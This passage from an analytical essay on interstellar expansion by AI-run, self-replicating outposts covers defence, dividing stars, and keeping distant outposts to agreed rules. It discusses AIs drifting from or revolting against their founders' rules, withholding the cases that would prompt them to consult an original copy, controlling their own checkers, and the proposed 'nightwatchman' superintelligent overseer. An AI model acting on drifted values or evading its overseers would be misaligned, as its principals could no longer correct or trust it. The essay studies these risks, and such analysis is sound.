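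The most extreme threat is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, no defence would help. One participant in the debate about cosmic competition, after talking to better-informed people, put the chance that this is possible at about 40 per cent, but still thought defence dominance about 80 per cent likely in ordinary fights over resources. The two estimates are compatible because vacuum decay couldn't be used to gain territory. A single outpost might still be able to destroy everyone, even if every star were hard to conquer.

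In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres drew on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to argue that colonising the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation. The reply *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this "Hobbesian picture" of space "largely flawed and unpersuasive", though it agrees that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. Torres has the better case if destruction takes few resources, because each side then has to fear a first strike from neighbours it can't observe in time. If destruction takes as many resources as conquest, the distance between neighbours should prevent war.

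### Racing, dividing the stars or going together

The calculations are most informative about the energy of flight, and they suggest that racing would waste little of it in a single wave from one solar system. They are much less informative about warships, repeated waves or hostile messages. Regardless of these factors, racing also has the drawback that a side may lose stars to a faster rival if it pauses to test its AIs or think about what its outposts are for.

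An agreement to divide the stars would remove that pressure. The sides could split the sky by direction, which would also keep their craft apart. Suppose both can already fly as fast as dust allows, and one has 80 per cent of the resources and the other 20. If each side's chance of winning a star is proportional to the number of probes it sends, racing would win them, on average, 80 and 20 per cent of the stars. Agreeing on those shares in advance would give both the same result without using resources on losing probes.

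The richer side has less reason to agree if it can pre-empt its rival completely. The weaker side's bargaining power then comes from secrecy, risky launches, or its ability to interfere at home. Dai adds that a party that can credibly threaten to burn resources may extract a better deal than a cautious or altruistic one, so a bargain could avoid all the waste and still reward the party that threatened it.

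A single coordinated expansion would avoid duplicate probes and could set its own pace, waiting for better craft without the risk of losing stars to rivals. But it would spread the same aims and mistakes to every star. Stone is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, but also expects that a single actor who seized control would probably do something awful with it. Critics of tight coordination reply that competition has driven much of humanity's moral progress and that a united galaxy might be a tyranny.

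Division looks like the best of the three if stars are easy to defend, because each side could then pursue its own aims without rushing to keep up with its neighbours. If stars are easy to destroy, dividing them leaves many parties able to ruin everything, and the argument for a common authority is much stronger. Nobody knows which is true, and there is little time to choose. Hanson thinks a rich, fast-growing home can at first overrun expeditions that break away, but loses that power as its growth slows and the frontier moves farther away. Sandberg expects speed itself to cause little waste, but warns that major waste could follow if the parties lose contact before setting good ground rules.

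## Keeping distant outposts to agreed rules

An agreement to divide the stars works only if outposts keep to it when nobody from home can reach them. The evidence comes from the history of slow communication, simple mathematical models, and arguments about what AIs could enforce.

### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose an outpost 10 light-years away sends craft to seize a neighbour's star in year 0. People at home find out in year 10. If they launch a force that day at half the speed of light, it arrives in year 30, and an outpost whose industry doubles every ten years will be eight times larger by then. A force travelling at a tenth of light speed arrives in year 110, when the outpost could be 2,000 times larger. Either force would also have to attack, and the defender probably has the advantage.

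Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applies the same reasoning to galaxies. The inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies might learn of a conquest only after millions of years, and those in each galaxy would rather strengthen their own defences than use resources to punish the conqueror.

Governments on Earth have coped with long delays, but not with delays like these.

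| Route | One-way delay for a message |
|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, by radio | 4 to 24 minutes |
| Sun to Neptune, by radio | 4 hours |
| England to Australia, by ship in the 19th century | About 3 months |
| Spain to the Philippines, by ship | About a year |
| Sun to Alpha Centauri, by radio | A little over 4 years |
| Across the galaxy's disc, by radio | 100,000 years |

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries despite longer delays, partly by leaving many decisions to people there. Officials in its American colonies could set aside an unsuitable royal order with the formula "I obey but do not comply."

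Soldiers in these empires also travelled as fast as letters, an advantage no interstellar government would have. A force flying at a tenth of light speed would take ten times as long to arrive as news sent at light speed. Colonial governors usually expected to go home, where the king could reward or punish them, whereas an AI at an outpost would never have to.

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* concludes that no single capital can govern in the ordinary sense across such delays, and predicts many centres of authority linked by shared technical standards. This may be too pessimistic about the solar system, where even Neptune is only hours away by radio, but it is much more convincing about other stars.

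Milder penalties are slow too. Home could stop sending designs and software, but that would hurt only an outpost that still needed them. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to create pleasure if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. He may never find out, because from a distance a computer running copies of Earl looks much like any other.

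### Four ways to depart from an agreed purpose

Not every outpost that breaks a rule means to. Suppose the founders want to protect any world with life on it from mining.

| Cause | What happens | What could prevent or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | Damage to a file deletes the ban | Comparing the file with other copies |
| Value drift | Over centuries, the AIs come to think that microbes don't count as life | Asking an unchanged copy of the original AI |
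| Revolt | The AIs understand the ban and mine anyway | An overseer strong enough to stop them |
| Flawed original aim | The founders never thought to include microbes | Freedom to revise the rules |

An outpost that resists every change to its rules is well protected against copying errors and drift, but it will also preserve the founders' mistakes. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that nearly every past society made serious moral errors, that ours is probably making some too, and that settlers could spread them irreversibly throughout the universe. Someone who shares this worry should want some drift, as long as it is toward better values.

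### Ten thousand altered lines

Even very rare errors add up over a whole galaxy. Suppose expeditions found 10 billion outposts, and each founding has a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected change to the rules. The expected number of changes is

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁴

so about 10,000 outposts start with newly altered rules, and each can pass them on to a line of descendants.

If every craft flies straight from the Sun, 10,000 outposts end up with altered rules. If settlement instead spreads in short hops, and the average outpost is 5,000 copies removed from the original, about half a per cent of outposts, or 50 million, inherit at least one change. Most changes would do nothing or break something, but a change that made an outpost copy itself sooner would spread.

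One in a million is a very high error rate for a digital file, though. A computer can calculate a short "fingerprint" from a file and compare it with the original's. With a standard 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a randomly damaged file passes is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, which is negligible even over 10 billion foundings. If outposts do change at a rate of one in a million, the cause will almost certainly be something else, such as a faulty checker, deliberate tampering, or what the AIs learn after they start work.

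Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the general case for stability in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argued that error correction could preserve a detailed record of an AI's goals almost perfectly, and that stored copies of the original AI could guard against drift. If the working AIs faced a question their instructions didn't settle, they could wake an original, explain the situation and ask what it thought. An institution run this way might pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years, unless something more powerful overthrew it.

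The argument about storage is very strong, but the one about drift is weaker because the working AIs decide when to wake the original and what to tell it. An AI that hasn't noticed its own drift may see no reason to consult the original, and one that has noticed may prefer its new values. Consulting the original on a fixed schedule would help in the first case. The second case amounts to a revolt, and error correction can't stop an AI that controls the checker.

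### Errors in the machines themselves

Machines can pass on faults even when their computer files stay intact. A worn lathe, for example, can cut slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggested that this kind of error might explain why nobody has seen alien probes.

He took the idea from cell biology. Cells build proteins with machines called ribosomes, which are partly made of protein, so a bad ribosome can build worse ones. Below a critical accuracy, the faults grow with each generation until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level, and healthy cells are normally in that range.

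Kowald's illustrative model has two equations:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k ÷ (S(n) − S_d)

S is how well a probe of generation n works, q is the share of function that survives each copying, and T is the time needed to make the next copy. S_d is the level of function at which copying fails completely, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald supposes that each copying loses 5 per cent of function, that copying fails when 10 per cent is left, and that the first copying takes 500 years. He also supposes that probes fly at 1 per cent of light speed between stars 5 light-years apart. The probes then cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get past 225 light-years.

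The distance depends heavily on the 5 per cent loss per generation. By the same formula, a 1 per cent loss would let the probes travel about 1,100 light-years. To cross the galaxy's disc in hops of 5 light-years, they would have to lose less than about 0.012 per cent per generation.

The model guarantees decline because it assumes each generation is worse than the last. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this in principle, as cells do. He argues that they wouldn't bother, since high accuracy makes copying slower, and people who live a few thousand years at most won't care much about stars their probes reach in 40,000 years. This is a weak explanation for the absence of probes from every civilisation, because an AI with no fixed lifespan might care a great deal. Engineers can also stop some errors from building up. A workshop that measures lengths against the wavelength of light from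 a particular atom doesn't inherit the errors of its parent's gauges, because that wavelength is the same at every star.

An outpost that wears out and stops is fairly harmless to anyone trying to enforce rules. It would be worse if an overseer's sensors wore out while the factories it was supposed to watch kept working.

### Predatory probes

A copying error might also produce a probe that uses other probes as raw material. A finished probe contains refined metal and working chips, so dismantling one could be easier than mining an asteroid.

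Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated such predators and their prey travelling between neighbouring stars in a group of 500. The two populations usually settled at steady levels, or rose and fell over periods of roughly nine million years. Large numbers of prey survived, so Forgan doubts that predators can answer the Fermi question.

Forgan's predators depended on prey, as foxes depend on rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that a mutated probe could probably still mine rock. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, their equations are

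dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

α is the growth rate of the originals, B the rate at which they mutate, and β the rate at which mutants eat them. δ is how much mutants gain from eating originals, γ is the rate at which mutants break down, and A is how fast they grow by mining. Forgan's model has no A. If A is larger than γ, the mutants keep multiplying even with nothing to hunt. Once y exceeds (α − B) ÷ β, the originals lose more probes than they build, and they die out.

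The total number of probes still grows exponentially, so Chen and colleagues agree with Forgan about the Fermi question. But the result is much worse for the people who sent the probes, because the galaxy fills with machines that no longer serve their purpose.

These equations ignore distance. Keith Wiley argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that predators can't catch the originals at the settlement front. The originals are spreading in every direction at full speed when the first predator appears, and a predator also has to stop to copy itself. But his argument assumes infinite space. In a real galaxy, the front eventually reaches the edge, and the predators can then catch up.

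Chen and colleagues also advise against making probes shut down when they mutate so much that they no longer recognise the originals. Linking recognition to feeding makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both and create a predator that eats only the originals. They would keep the two systems separate and let any mutants spread. That is reasonable for someone who only wants as many probes as possible, but anyone who cares what the probes do should want a shutdown system, preferably one that shares no parts with the feeding system.

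In all these models the prey are passive. An outpost run by a capable AI would notice a neighbour consuming its factories and defend itself, so mindless predators seem more dangerous to small survey probes than to mature outposts. An intelligent predator, or one designed as a weapon, would be harder to stop.

### Whether every new outpost adds to the danger

Spreading out protects a civilisation against local disasters. Jordan Stone argues that it also multiplies the chances of a disaster that nobody can escape. If any outpost could destroy the whole galaxy, safety would require every outpost to refrain from doing so for ever.

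If 10 billion outposts each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the galaxy would have a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year. The chance would be 63 per cent within a century and more than 99 per cent within 500 years. Stone concludes that interstellar travel should wait until somebody has worked out how to govern the galaxy.

This depends on whether such disasters are possible, and the probabilities given here are guesses. Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate, since physicists haven't ruled it out and nobody could defend against it. Stone gives it a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25 per cent that a very advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. Stone gives a 20 per cent chance to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and 10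 per cent to time travel. He treats self-replicating weapons as certainly possible but isn't sure they could destroy a whole galaxy.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than particle accelerators can reach, and that these collisions have not destroyed space. This is good evidence that present-day accelerators are safe, but weaker evidence that a civilisation could safely use a star's output to create conditions that never occur naturally.

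Other replies don't depend on physics. The calculation treats outposts as independent, but if they all run similar AIs with similar values, they may all refrain. Stone accepts this, and thinks that advanced minds might also converge on the same moral views. The annual risk may also fall over time. If the risk in the example halved every century, the expected number of disasters over all time would be about two, which is still terrible. If it also started out 100 times lower, the galaxy would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

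Aliens complicate the case for restraint. If a disaster can cross galaxies and other civilisations exist, humanity could be perfectly careful and still be destroyed. Our survival so far isn't much reassurance, because a bubble of vacuum decay would arrive at almost the same moment as its first light.

So the argument is strong only for disasters that are possible, unstoppable, and easy enough for a single outpost to cause. At least one danger might meet all three conditions, so some people want an overseer in place before the first launch.

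### The nightwatchman

Forethought proposes sending an overseer with every expedition. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The overseer is a superintelligence, and the proposal works like this:

1. **Before launch.** People agree on a short universal code and on the nightwatchman's design. Expeditions may have to wait until they have done so.
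2. **Aboard.** Every craft carries a nightwatchman. Very slow craft and those that can't replicate could be exceptions, because they pose no threat.
3. **At the outpost.** The nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone else in the system. It watches the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and makes sure that each of these either shares its aims or can't interfere. It or a trusted delegate can inspect how others use their computers.
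4. **What it forbids.** Nobody may seize other people's resources, do anything that could destroy the universe, or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. No craft may leave without its own nightwatchman, or break any rules against wasteful racing.
5. **What it permits.** People can otherwise govern themselves as they like. They can also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between systems, so Earl would no longer have to take Andy's word.
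6. **Updates.** The nightwatchmen accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote, and warnings about newly discovered dangers. They might also collect taxes for public goods.

This solves the problem of delay, because the enforcer is already there when someone starts to break a rule. It also has to work almost perfectly. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and all time, to be far below one. To get it down to 0.01 with 10 billion outposts, each nightwatchman can have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing. Engineers can't rely on testing to show this, because they would need about three trillion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident.

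Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software will be enough. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for the core of the seL4 operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, showing that the code meets its specification. But a proof can't show that the specification is right, and nobody has a precise definition of astronomical suffering. A rule against launching unapproved craft would be much easier to specify.

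Updating the rules would be slow. If officials at the centre of the galaxy counted votes on a change, those from the most distant outposts would take about 50,000 years to arrive, and the result would take another 50,000 to get back. A warning about a new way to trigger vacuum decay would travel no faster than the bubble of decay. Forethought expects few such warnings, because a civilisation should know most of the relevant physics before it leaves home.

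### Objections from the proposal's own authors

Forethought accepts that the plan could lock in a bad code. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it. Forethought defends the plan by arguing that other solutions, such as filling the universe with a single kind of pleasure or letting an AI make every important decision, lock in more.

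The second objection is that if every nightwatchman has the same bug, every outpost has the same all-powerful and defective ruler. Forethought suggests using different designs to enforce the same code, but notes that each new design is another chance of a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every outpost is affected. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the outposts, all ten are almost certain not to be flawed, but there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. Variety therefore helps greatly against tyranny, which stays in the systems where it occurs, but increases the risk of vacuum decay, for which one failure anywhere is enough.

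An outpost could instead carry two nightwatchmen of different designs, each able to veto a dangerous act. Such an act would go ahead only if both failed to catch it, but either one could abuse its veto. The added safety might be worth that risk if the veto covered only a few actions, such as launching a craft.

The third objection is surveillance. To detect superweapons, secret launches and attempts to disable it, the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site. Some people would find life under it less worthwhile, however well it behaved. Forethought would make the monitoring very strict for vacuum decay and looser for unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Most lives might come after that and so escape the surveillance, but nobody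 could then stop astronomical suffering.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought doesn't think any present government should have this kind of power, but it expects people will eventually be able to build AIs with provable limits.

The updates make that condition harder to meet. A nightwatchman might provably obey its code and still become a tyrant if someone gained control of the authority that changes the code. Either the guarantee would have to cover that authority too, or the most important limits would have to be permanent, which would make lock-in worse.

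### Dividing galaxies in AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also briefly includes the nightwatchman in its plan for dividing up the universe. The scenario, published in July 2026, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved the material on space to an epilogue and a supplement because auctions of galaxies might put off readers in Washington.

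The supplement suggests protecting property by putting a nightwatchman on every probe sent to settle another star. The nightwatchman would stop colonists from sending craft to take what belongs to others. The scenario also includes universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, and the supplement acknowledges that advanced AI may have to work out exactly what these rights cover.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes rules for dividing resources under which people receive claims on space that they can sell for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The authors also consider releasing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on, and reserving 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically.

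If 8 billion people divided the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate equally, each would get two and a half, including a quarter of a galaxy from the first release of 10 per cent. Releasing the rest slowly would lose very little to the expansion of the universe. But somebody would have to keep settlers out of the unreleased 90 per cent for at least a century, which would be very difficult without an overseer on every craft.

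*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* objects that selling claims would make permanent the wealth gap that exists when advanced AI arrives. For a mind made of software, more energy means more years of life, so someone with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers gained control of industry. It proposes either banning sales altogether or distributing each new shell of space, 1,000 light-years thick, through a later contest or civic process. A reader pointed out that people could gain extra shares in the later rounds by copying themselves. The author suggested counting all the copies as one person, which would be unfair to copies that had lived separate lives for centuries.

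The comparison with Russia is a good warning about early sales, when few people could know what a galaxy is worth. A waiting period or a slow release would solve much of that problem without a permanent ban. *On Owning Galaxies* makes a more basic objection, that it shows a lack of imagination to assume property rights will survive superintelligence at all. They would survive under a nightwatchman whose code included them, so the people who write the code would in effect decide who owns the universe.

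### Other ways to keep control

There are several alternatives to the nightwatchman, some of which planners could combine.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-governing outposts | No single error or ruler affects everyone | Nobody can stop cruelty or a galaxy-wide disaster |
| Probes that can't replicate | No runaway copying and no new powers | They can't build lasting industry |
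| Limits on range or copies | Errors have fewer generations to build up | Anyone who ignores the limit gets the remaining stars |
| Delay before the first launch | More time to choose aims and test AIs | It needs control of every launch site |
| A nightwatchman | Stops named harms on the spot | Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance |
| A single ruling AI | Can prevent any harm it recognises | Nobody can correct its mistakes |

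Self-government is the natural choice if no outpost can destroy the others, but it leaves the victims of a cruel outpost without help. How much that matters depends partly on how common cruel outposts would be, which no one can estimate yet.

A limit on the number of generations of outposts is more reliable when it is low. Suppose each outpost founds two more, a counter stops the process after a set number of generations, and the counter has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each founding. Ten generations involve about 2,000 foundings, so there is only a 0.2 per cent chance that any counter breaks. Thirty generations involve about 2 billion foundings, so around 2,000 counters break, and the lines that carry them keep spreading past the limit. A ban on replication avoids this problem, but it would allow little more than surveys and small bases, because an outpost that can make everything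 it needs can also make a starship.

A single ruling AI spread across light-years would consist of billions of copies that couldn't consult one another in time, so it would face the same problems of error and drift as the nightwatchmen, and it would have more power to misuse. *AI 2040* seeks a middle course on Earth, in which AIs hold what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", including the power to refuse a nuclear launch, while people continue to make ordinary policy. At a distant outpost, that division would last only as long as the AIs chose to respect it.

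Delay is the easiest of these choices to reverse, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an untested superintelligence with permanent power. A slow craft that leaves too early needn't ruin the plan. If it flies at 1 per cent of light speed to a star 10 light-years away, a nightwatchman that leaves 500 years later at 10 per cent of light speed would arrive 400 years before it. But nothing could overtake a craft already flying at close to the speed of light, and Forethought warns that a rogue outpost might overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late. A delay therefore has to cover at least fast craft that can replicate.

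### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

Existing law covers little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory, bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it, but no government could usefully supervise a company 10 light-years away.

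The treaty doesn't specify who owns material that a company mines, and it doesn't mention self-replicating machines or AI. It is also unclear which country, if any, would be responsible for a craft that an outpost's machines built from local rock. The treaty has no court or police force of its own, and a country can leave with a year's notice. *Space Citizen* describes the institutions of space governance as products of the twentieth century, when states were the main actors.

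The treaty is more useful at the launch site, because every craft that could start an expedition today has to leave from Earth, where a government can inspect it and refuse a licence. *Space governance*, from 80,000 Hours, argues that early work on the rules could make an irreversible mistake less likely, but that it is much less clear how to make a real difference here than on the problems 80,000 Hours ranks highest. *How to make the future better* points to a nearer concern, the ability to grab unowned resources within the solar system. Governments would find it much harder to control departures once a company or an AI could mine an asteroid and build a starship there.
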